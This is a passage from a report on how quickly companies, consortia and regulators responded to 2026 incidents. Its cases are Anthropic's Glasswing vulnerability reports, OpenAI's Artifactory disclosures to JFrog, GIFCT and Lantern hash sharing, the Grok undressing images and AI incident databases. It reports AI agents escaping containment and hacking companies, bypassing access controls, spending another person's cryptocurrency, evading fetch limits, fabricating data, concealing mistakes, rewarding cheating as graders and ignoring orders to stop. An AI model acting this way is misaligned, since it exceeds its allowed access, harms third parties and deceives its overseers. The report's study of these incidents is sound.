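Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. In May it said the number of patches was low because the 90-day window had only just begun, some projects patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The window no longer explains much, since all 1,596 flaws in the May count had passed 90 days by 20 August. Even if every patch known in November had fixed one of those flaws, about 61% of them would still have had no known patch. Some of the 1,596 reports may have been mistaken, since Anthropic sent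 1,129 of them without checking them first.

Most candidates have not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms reproduce each flaw and write the report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, of which 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. This notification delay is also partly deliberate, because several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

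Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. This shortens the notification delay but leaves maintainers to find out which reports are real. The burden is also uneven. Of the published CVE records, 13 concern wolfSSL, an encryption library, and 12 concern FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely.

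Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's Glasswing programme about five months after it started. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while its dashboard showed 421. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the count. Inflated ratings are harmful because overloaded maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

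Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, since the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it. That is a reasonable way to test the model but a poor measure of how useful a report is to the person receiving it.

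Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and was asking for trust. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal, though, and Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in a ledger. Nobody can reconstruct the flaw from its fingerprint, but outsiders can check that the two match once Anthropic reveals the details. The fingerprints are less useful for measuring delay, because the dates beside them come from Anthropic's own records and the company updated the ledger in bulk.

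Organisations that could fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a weaker Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic, which sells the tool. The flaws may not be comparable, but a company that finds a flaw in its own code needs no outside report, embargo or volunteer. Much of the open-source delay therefore comes from the handover between organisations.

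Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written reports before Mythos. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 for that reason. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five findings in curl, of which one was confirmed as a vulnerability. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings first and help write the patches. That seems better suited to the problem than sending reports faster.

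The vulnerability databases were struggling too. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add severity scores and product details to every new CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database, and prioritized flaws under attack and software important to the government. Glasswing began that same month, so Mythos did not cause the backlog. By November maintainers and others had issued 733 identifiers for flaws that Claude models found, 503 of them GitHub advisories. Commercial vendors added to the load. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026) discusses a record monthly release of fixes by Microsoft in summer 2026. A company that has to test each patch before installing it cannot easily keep up with that many.

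### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory by exploiting them, so OpenAI had to act as a finder under coordinated disclosure while it was still investigating the agents' break-ins. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had many other customers who ran the software on their own machines.

The agents had been using the flaw behind the takeover since 26 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The escape on 8 July relied on a separate unknown flaw. By 21 July, after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI had reported that flaw too and was working on a patch with the vendor, which it had not yet named.

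JFrog reserved CVE numbers on 23 July and released fixes on 27 July. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced that cloud customers were already protected and that self-hosted customers should upgrade. A day later, OpenAI publicly named Artifactory. The Dutch government's cyber security centre (NCSC) had published an advisory by 31 July, according to its *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026).

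| Delay | Flaw used from 26 June | Flaw used from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 days | at least 11 days |
| Notification of JFrog | about 1 day | 2 days or less |
| Receipt by JFrog | not published | not published |
| Action: fix released to all customers | up to 21 days | 6 to 8 days |
| Action: last customer upgraded | unknown | unknown |

The 21-day figure is correct only if the July release fixed the flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July, which neither company has stated. Both repairs were quick by the 90-day convention. OpenAI notified JFrog far sooner than it notified Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. It had a working relationship with JFrog's security team and needed the patch itself.

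JFrog later wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". This is hard to match to the dates, because the rebuild of 6 July did not contain the agents, and on 21 July, two days after the alert, OpenAI was still describing patches as work in progress. JFrog may have meant an event that neither company has dated. Its claim also concerns only OpenAI. Other customers had no fix before the end of July at the earliest, unless JFrog warned them privately.

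The public record does not show clearly how dangerous the flaws were. JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the CVE record for one of them, credits an OpenAI employee and gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10. CISA's assessment, added the same day, lists exploitation as "none". Either the agents had not used this flaw, or CISA did not know about their use of it or did not count it. Knowing which would help customers decide how urgently to upgrade, but JFrog has not published a list matching its CVE numbers to the agents' actions.

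Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) lists another flaw credited to OpenAI, which JFrog published on 12 August with a low severity score. On 28 August JFrog disclosed a different Artifactory flaw, which attackers soon used. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Customers who ran their own copies of Artifactory had at most five days to upgrade before the attacks were public knowledge.

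JFrog has since become more guarded. On 26 October it released fixes for several severe flaws without describing them, and promised details and CVE numbers after a review, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. Customers must now log in to download new versions. Withholding the description gives customers time to install the fixes before attackers know where to look, although attackers who obtain the new version can still compare it with the old one to find the flaws. JFrog is also asking administrators to interrupt their systems for an upgrade without telling them what it fixes.

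## The record of platform safety consortia

A video of a killing does harm when people see it, and anyone who sees it can copy it. Social media companies therefore cannot contain it through secrecy, as a software company can by hiding a flaw until its customers have installed the repair. They have responded by forming consortia, permanent groups of competing companies that warn one another about harmful files and accounts. Their emergencies run over hours, so their record shows how companies cope when there is no time for an embargo.

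### How hash sharing works

The main tool is a shared database of hashes. When moderators at one company find a harmful picture, software turns it into a short string of digits, called a hash, and the company adds the hash to the database. The other members compute a hash for each new upload and check it against the database. Nobody has to send the picture itself, and outsiders cannot easily rebuild it from the hash.

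An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels and summarises its broad patterns of light and dark as 256 numbers. Numbers above the median become 1s and those below it become 0s. Facebook suggests treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 31 positions. Two random strings would differ in about 128, so chance matches should be rare, although the hashes of real pictures are less varied than random strings.

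Raising the limit of 31 catches more edited copies but also more innocent pictures. Someone who crops a picture heavily, or films it on another screen, can still produce a hash that matches nothing on the list. A new picture also matches nothing until a person has found and judged it, so the method is nearly useless against a program that makes a different picture each time. Small platforms often lack the staff to run the comparison or check the results, and a file that large companies block can spread from a small site through links.

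Companies also disagree about what is harmful. Child abuse images cause the least disagreement because they are illegal almost everywhere. People at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, grade every item before its hash goes on the charity's list, and they assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A video of a terrorist attack is harder to judge because the same footage can be propaganda on one page and news or evidence on another.

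### The protocol built after Christchurch

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. GIFCT had a hash database at the time but no procedure for a live emergency.

Facebook later reported that fewer than 200 people had watched the stream live and none had alerted the company. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after New Zealand police called. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone had put a copy on a file-sharing site.

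In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. The other 300,000 reached the site before Facebook took them down. Nobody knows how many copies it missed, and the count doesn't cover other platforms. Users kept altering the video, and the companies shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions.

GIFCT responded with its *Content Incident Protocol*, which sets four conditions for declaring an incident: a real attack, a video of it by the attacker or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and distribution that has reached members' platforms or is so wide that this looks inevitable. GIFCT and its members first share what they know about an event. If it meets the conditions, GIFCT's operating board, which consists of member companies, declares an incident. GIFCT then alerts all members, opens the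 database to hashes of the attacker's material and informs the affected government. Each member decides for itself what to remove. GIFCT closes the incident when attempts to upload copies have fallen, and then holds a debrief.

### Halle and Buffalo

GIFCT was slow to activate the protocol the first time. On 9 October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed it on Twitch, where the video got about 2,200 views. According to the NZ Herald, about five hours passed between the members' first messages and the activation. The delay did less damage than it might have, because mainstream platforms of all sizes removed the video promptly without waiting for the activation. VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response* found that the video spread widely only on fringe sites with little moderation. In May 2020 GIFCT activated the protocol about 90 minutes after a shooting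 began in Glendale, Arizona.

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch cut off his stream within two minutes of the violence starting. The shooting began at about 2:30 p.m., but GIFCT did not activate the protocol until 4:52 p.m. Members were already exchanging messages, but GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) explains that they could share hashes of the attacker's material only after the activation. The timing of the board's decision therefore kept members from using the most useful tool during the hours when people were making the first copies.

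GIFCT closed the incident after 25 hours and 39 minutes. Members had added hashes for about 870 visibly distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). GIFCT had announced a year earlier that it would also match web links and PDF copies of attackers' manifestos, but neither capability was ready. The lack of link matching mattered because someone had posted the Buffalo video on Streamable, a video host outside GIFCT, and users could share the link on members' sites.

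People drew opposite conclusions about GIFCT from the same attack. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question* counted more than three million views in a short time and called this a failure. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who coordinated an international pledge made after Christchurch, told RNZ (2022) that the video had not gone viral, partly because GIFCT had acted quickly. Both had a stake in the answer, since the Counter Extremism Project campaigns for tougher rules and Ash was defending his own programme.

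The figures are inconclusive. GIFCT acknowledges that its count of 870 distinct items does not measure how often people uploaded or watched the video. Twitch's two minutes compare very well with Facebook's 29, but they reflect one company's monitoring more than the consortium's work. The Buffalo case is reasonable evidence that a platform can remove the original almost at once and still lose control of the copies.

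In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its old scheme with three types of activation: one for material the attacker made, one for attackers with a large online presence, and an advisory for unclear events. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 activations between January and early October 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Some of the rise comes from the broader categories, since only seven of the 21 concerned material the attacker had made. The list gives dates but no times, so it does not show whether the extra practice has made GIFCT faster.

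### Lantern

Hashes identify files, but a person who abuses children online may use several platforms and never post a known picture. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023 to let companies share other clues, such as usernames, links and search terms. A company that finds an abuser on its service can upload these "signals", and the others check them against their own records.

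The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a successful case of information sharing between companies. Meta investigated a man after a request from police and shared what it found. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those findings to identify 18 accounts connected with suspected sales of abuse material. Block would have had trouble detecting a problem from the payments alone.

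The totals are less encouraging.

| Lantern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Links acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but action against accounts fell 69% from the figure in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The Tech Coalition warns that reporting is voluntary and that its figures are minimums, but under-reporting probably does not explain the fall, because more than twice as many companies reported outcomes in 2025 as in 2024.

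The kind of signal shared may explain more of it. Only 6,941 signals, or 0.7%, contained account information, and almost all the rest were links and hashes. The Tech Coalition wants members to share more clues about each offender and to focus on recent events, because some signals describe activity that other companies have already found and dealt with.

Only five companies connected their systems directly to Lantern in 2025. Another 22 had to view signals on a web page, and four had not finished setting up access. A signal about a child in danger may therefore wait until somebody logs in, as OpenAI's email waited in the Services Australia mailbox. The Tech Coalition does not publish how long members take to read or act on signals.

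### Criticisms and replies

Both consortia are hard to inspect. Outsiders cannot search GIFCT's database, which held 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024 according to GIFCT (2025), and they could learn little from a list of hashes anyway. A journalist who suspects that members have blocked a news clip cannot look it up. Some of this secrecy is justified, because anyone who could test files against the list could keep editing a video until it no longer matched.

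Secrecy makes wrongful removals harder to correct. If one company mislabels a file, others can repeat the mistake. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR before Lantern's launch, considered the similar risk that several platforms might shut out an innocent user at once. Both consortia reply that a match is only a clue and that each company must apply its own rules, and Lantern does not enforce anything automatically. This safeguard is sound in principle, but BSR also warned that some small companies may be unable to check every signal by hand.

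Lantern's members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because the retention period had ended and others possibly because they were wrong. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a deleted signal, so neither it nor outsiders can tell how many were wrong.

Independent reviews have been occasional. BSR reviewed Lantern's extension to banks and to AI-generated material in 2025, and GIFCT drew on an independent review when it redesigned its protocol. The *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023), by a GIFCT working group, had already recommended measuring how long it takes to activate the protocol and to act on content. GIFCT's basic records contain discrepancies that an auditor would need to resolve. Its annual report counts seven activations in 2024, but its public list shows five. Its pages also give two dates, nine days apart, for an activation in Turkey,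 and list the Glendale activation at noon, although the shooting happened that evening.

Both groups also depend heavily on a few companies. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on GIFCT's board. After a human rights assessment, GIFCT added two elected seats. Discord and Twitch hold them in 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*, but the three founders can still outvote both. Lantern runs on software that Meta donates, and Meta took part in all four cases that the Tech Coalition chose to describe. If Meta lost interest, Lantern would lose its host and probably its most active investigator.

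X, formerly Twitter, no longer has a seat on GIFCT's board. Members had worried that X's place there damaged the group's credibility, according to Digital Watch's *X faces scrutiny for hosting extremist content*. A consortium can push out a member that does not share its aims, but then has less influence over that company.

### The Grok images

The consortia assume that a platform wants to remove harmful files. In the Grok case, the platform's own chatbot was making them. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. In December 2025 Grok's image editing became available to all users, and people began uploading photographs of women and children and telling Grok to undress them. Grok's account posted the results on X.

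The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including more than 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records the official reactions, and *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) continues the record to the end of the month.

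| Date in January 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its remedies. Paris prosecutors confirmed an investigation. |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, told X to explain itself by 9 January. |
| 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. |
| 9 | Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. X limited the image tool to paying users. |
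| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. |
| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation. |
| 14 | X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. |
| 15 | Canada's privacy commissioner extended an investigation of X to include xAI. |
| 26 | The European Commission opened formal proceedings. |

Apple also acted, but privately. It found that X and Grok had broken its rules and threatened to remove Grok from the App Store, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected the first attempt at a fix and accepted a later one. The public learned of this only when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators.

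The delays in the two emergencies compare as follows.

| Delay | Buffalo, 2022 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | about a week from the start of the flood to wide press coverage |
| Attribution | none | none, since Grok's own account posted the images |
| Notification | 2 hours 20 minutes to activation, with some messages earlier | first formal notice on 2 January, as the story broke |
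| Receipt | not published | at most 4 days for Ofcom's demand |
| Action | 25 hours 39 minutes until GIFCT closed the incident | 12 days from India's notice to a limit on editing pictures of real people |

In the Grok case, nearly all the delay after detection was in taking action. This was unusual among the AI incidents of 2026, in which defenders spent most of the delay finding out what had happened or telling one another.

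### Why regulators acted separately

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* argues that governments wanted to act on the Grok episode but lacked the infrastructure to act together. It calls the episode an easy case because no country protects child abuse images as free speech. It proposes that national AI safety institutes commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours.

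Such a network would probably have changed little in January. Regulators could see the images on X and read about them in newspapers, and nobody doubted that Grok had made them. They lacked a way to make xAI stop everywhere at once. xAI restricted Grok in places where the images were illegal, so each government could get a remedy for its own users and had less reason to wait for the others. Malaysia, for instance, restored access to Grok once X had added safeguards that satisfied its regulator.

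The case was also harder than it looks, because governments agreed that the images were vile but not on who had broken which law. The campaign group estimated that fewer than 1% of the images appeared to show children. The rest showed adults, and the law on those images varies much more. Australia's regulator had reviewed some images as possible child exploitation and found that they did not meet the legal threshold. Ireland's communications minister said that users, not X, were responsible. Lawfare reported that when Britain threatened action, the US State Department replied that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech".

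Authorities used whatever powers they already had. Canada treated the sexualised images as a misuse of personal data, while Britain asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service. Virginia and Oregon sued in November under consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Evidence collected for one of these cases may be of little use in the others.

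Online safety regulators have an international network, but it can only coordinate. Ofcom told Jahangir that national laws and limits on sharing information constrain cooperation. Ofcom also refused a freedom of information request for X's reply to its January questions, citing an absolute exemption. Some of this confidentiality is necessary, because companies answer more fully when their answers stay private. But it means several regulators may have asked X the same questions in January.

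The clearest coordination failure was that Apple examined a fix, found it inadequate and did not tell regulators, who needed to know. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development", although it kept its investigation open. It is unclear whether Apple had rejected the first update by then. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after the January changes. If Apple had shared its findings, Ofcom and others could have tested the app and website immediately.

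Apple's threat may have been the most effective step anyone took, since it covered iPhone users worldwide and needed no court. But X was also under pressure from two national blocks and several investigations when it announced its restrictions, so nobody outside the companies can say which one persuaded it. Relying on an app store is also risky because Apple enforces its own rules and can settle in private for less than a regulator would accept.

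Formal enforcement was the slowest part of the response. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission had still not reached a decision by 3 December, 311 days after it opened proceedings. The Act already required X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Regulators could have questioned X about the omission before Grok offered image editing to everyone, instead of having to question it about millions of pictures afterwards.

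## AI incident databases

Regulators need a record of past emergencies if they want to question companies before the next one. Several organisations keep public collections of AI incidents for this purpose, much as aviation authorities collect reports of accidents and near accidents. In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing a list of cases involving its own models. These records help show which kinds of harm recur, but they are poor sources for measuring delay because most give the dates of the event and the first news story and leave out what happened in between.

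### The main collections

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects "harms or near harms" from the deployment of AI systems. Anyone can submit a case. Human editors review it, give it a number and attach public reports about it. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Incident 1828 came from a victim, the research group Epoch AI, which reported that agents run by a safety-testing company had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website in late October.

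The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to track AI incidents in the news. Its monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI model then writes a summary and labels the event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and as a hazard if harm is only plausible. techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) introduced the definition of an incident to British technology companies.

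In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many cases as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor's software counts as an incident or hazard. Of nine entries dated 2 December, it classed six as hazards, and five of those were warnings or advice from public figures, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction. Another entry from that date concerns the pirated books that Anthropic used for training, which had led to a settlement the year before. An entry's date can therefore be that of a news story published long after the event.

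The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker that uses language models to rate the severity and causes of cases in the AI Incident Database. The tracker adds no cases of its own, so it has the same gaps as the database. The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as incidents, so its totals are not comparable with those of the other databases.

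None of these counts measures how often AI systems cause harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the database's editors, noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. The search was useful because few people outside Kosovo would have seen those reports, but the resulting entries do not show that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen there. Our World in Data warns that the database probably misses more cases in places with less media coverage.

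### One intrusion in two databases

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 has a long entry in the AI Incident Database and at least two short ones in the OECD monitor. The long entry, *Incident 1604* (2026), dates the incident to 11 July, which the editors inferred from Hugging Face's remark that the intruder had been active over the weekend. It lists OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. It does not list Modal or Modal's customer as harmed, although one of the 12 attached reports is about them.

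The editors have kept adding to the entry. Their notes now cover a reconstruction published on 25 September by researchers at Parse, who found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened links for the attack. The notes also give the dates of Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public attribution.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gives only one date, 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, thirteen days after the agents first reached the internet. The model that labelled the event classed it as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which overstates a break-in at a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the same intrusion and the Modal breach. Its summary states both that agents breached other companies and that no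 agents left OpenAI's network, which will confuse anyone who has not read the original reports.

| Delay | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Companies' timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | at most 5 days | not computable | at most 2 days 10 hours |
| Attribution | 5 days between public statements | not computable | 7 days |
| Notification of the public | at most 5 days | not computable | 3 days |
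| Receipt of the disclosure by OpenAI | not computable | not computable | 1 day or less |
| Action by OpenAI after reading it | not computable | not computable | 2 days |

The first and third figures for the AI Incident Database both measure the five days from 11 to 16 July. The entry does not give the date when Hugging Face discovered the intruder, so readers cannot tell how much of that time Hugging Face spent unaware and how much it spent preparing its disclosure. The attribution figure is too short because it starts when Hugging Face went public, three days after it locked the agents out.

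This entry is also unusually good because both companies published accounts of what happened. At least three of the 148 incidents added between May and July have no date. The database dates a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey to 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake. Many other dates fall on the first of a month, probably because the editors knew only the month.

### Studies of data quality

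MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how consistently people classify incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm for each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the risk categories of the EU's AI Act was higher, at 0.56, but based on only ten ratings.

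Organisations use severity to decide whom to alert and how quickly. If two experts disagree this much after reading the same reports, a rule that sets deadlines by severity will give similar cases different deadlines.

MIT found that several language models did at least as well as the human reviewers on severity, but the human score was low. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act categories. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level after the researchers rewrote its instructions, but they developed and tested the new wording on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some incidents for testing.

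Better ratings would not add information missing from the press reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) examined more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Even the Hugging Face entry attributes the escape to a software flaw but omits the impossible tasks that gave the agents a reason to look for one.

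The AI Incident Database lets developers and deployers attach an official response to a case, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, found very few such responses. It therefore uses press reports as evidence of how different groups react to AI harms. This is sensible, but the reports can't show when a company first knew of a problem.

### The lists that developers publish

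Before the Hugging Face intrusion, developers mostly described such cases in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. OpenAI had treated misaligned behaviour largely as a research question, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Of the 24 incidents from public documents in METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously.

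On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). A case could be included even if nobody outside the company was harmed, so the list covers behaviour that would seldom reach a newspaper or a public database.

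By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September, so detection took between 67 and 96 days. Public databases seldom include enough information to estimate the delay, even as a range.

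OpenAI's list also gives better information about causes. OpenAI rated one of the June cases critical because a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model, used as an automated grader, marked some of the responses correct. In training, a model learns to repeat whatever earns a good score. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suspects that graders of this kind rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face intrusion. A journalist could not have discovered what the grader did, because only OpenAI had the records.

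The companies are less open about who was affected. OpenAI did not name the hospital data website and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. In its 9 October account, Anthropic grouped its cases into four categories: commands run on a server through a basic software flaw, sensitive forms, data behind a token or a fee, and link-shortening services that Claude used to get around limits on fetching web pages. It named no organisations, but said it had notified every US government agency involved and briefed the White House.

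Outsiders know about the nine-day notification delay in Philadelphia only because the police spoke publicly. If the police had asked to remain anonymous, the false tip would have appeared in Anthropic's account as just another sensitive form.

A list also leaves out any case its search misses, and Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. A company can also hold back a case it knows about. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

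The totals are also hard to combine because the sources group events into incidents differently. In its July review, Anthropic counted six test runs as three incidents, and four of the runs were against the same organisation. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for 53 occasions on which OpenAI agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites. The OECD monitor split one intrusion between two entries.

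### Open models and widely used agents

Developers can compile these lists because they keep transcripts of their own tests. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer has no transcript, and the press will probably never hear of a minor accident.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to New York's new law on frontier models. The law defines the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang argue that a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it are better guides to risk, and that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model.

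Their most worrying example is from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. This demonstration does not show that such worms are circulating, but ordinary agents are already widespread. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and Meta's agent system, Muse, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September.

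Some accidents with AI agents do reach the databases. In February 2026 an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents, tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, although she told it to stop. She was well placed to recognise the problem and draw attention to it. A small shop owner who lost a customer list in the same way would probably blame the software and restore a backup without reporting the incident.

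The most serious control incidents in the 2026 record came from frontier developers' tests, but that does not establish that those tests are the main source of danger. Those companies searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and nobody has done anything similar for agents in small businesses. Collecting reports from every deployer would be expensive, and many of the reports would describe ordinary software faults. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with common standards for reports, which do not yet exist. A form that an agent program filled in automatically from its own logs would help, although the memo warns that models trained by trial and error have incentives to mislead investigators.

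### Uses during and after an incident

A public database can do almost nothing while an incident is under way. The AI Incident Database's editors created the Hugging Face entry on 22 July, according to a note in its Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026). Hugging Face had locked the agents out nine days earlier. Software can add a case faster, but only after a journalist has written about it. Hugging Face could have searched the databases for similar attacks on 13 July, but the most useful precedent, the takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory server, was not yet public.

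Databases are more useful after an incident, when they can reveal recurring problems. OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June, and the company has responded by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and by monitoring all of that activity for misaligned behaviour. Comparing cases across companies would require a common way of recording causes. The AI Incident Database already lets people add "variants", cases with the same cause, harm and system as a known incident, even if no newspaper has reported them.

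To make response speed measurable, a database would need a few more dates.

| Added field | Delay it would help to measure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the event, with the hour and time zone | detection | whoever holds the transcripts or server logs |
| First moment a defender noticed, and which defender | detection | that defender |
| Identification of the system responsible | attribution | usually the developer |
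| Each notice sent, and its recipient | notification | the sender |
| First reading by someone able to act | receipt | the recipient |
| Each shutdown, fix or warning | action | whoever carried it out |

Each date should be listed with its source and marked as exact, inferred or unknown. Otherwise a guess like 11 July looks as reliable as a time from a server log. Providing most of this would take developers little extra work, since they need the same dates for their own investigations. The receipt date is the hardest to get, because the recipient may not want to admit that an email sat unread.

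The AI Incident Database already has a page on reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* describes as the gap between an incident and the first published report of it. That gap is 83 days for the false tip in Philadelphia, and the added fields would show how much of it was detection delay.

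## Exercises, surveys and written response plans

Organisations can test whether they know whom to call before a real incident by holding a tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes an emergency, and the people who would have to respond say what they would do. Governments and companies have held several such exercises on AI since 2024.

### CISA's exercises with companies

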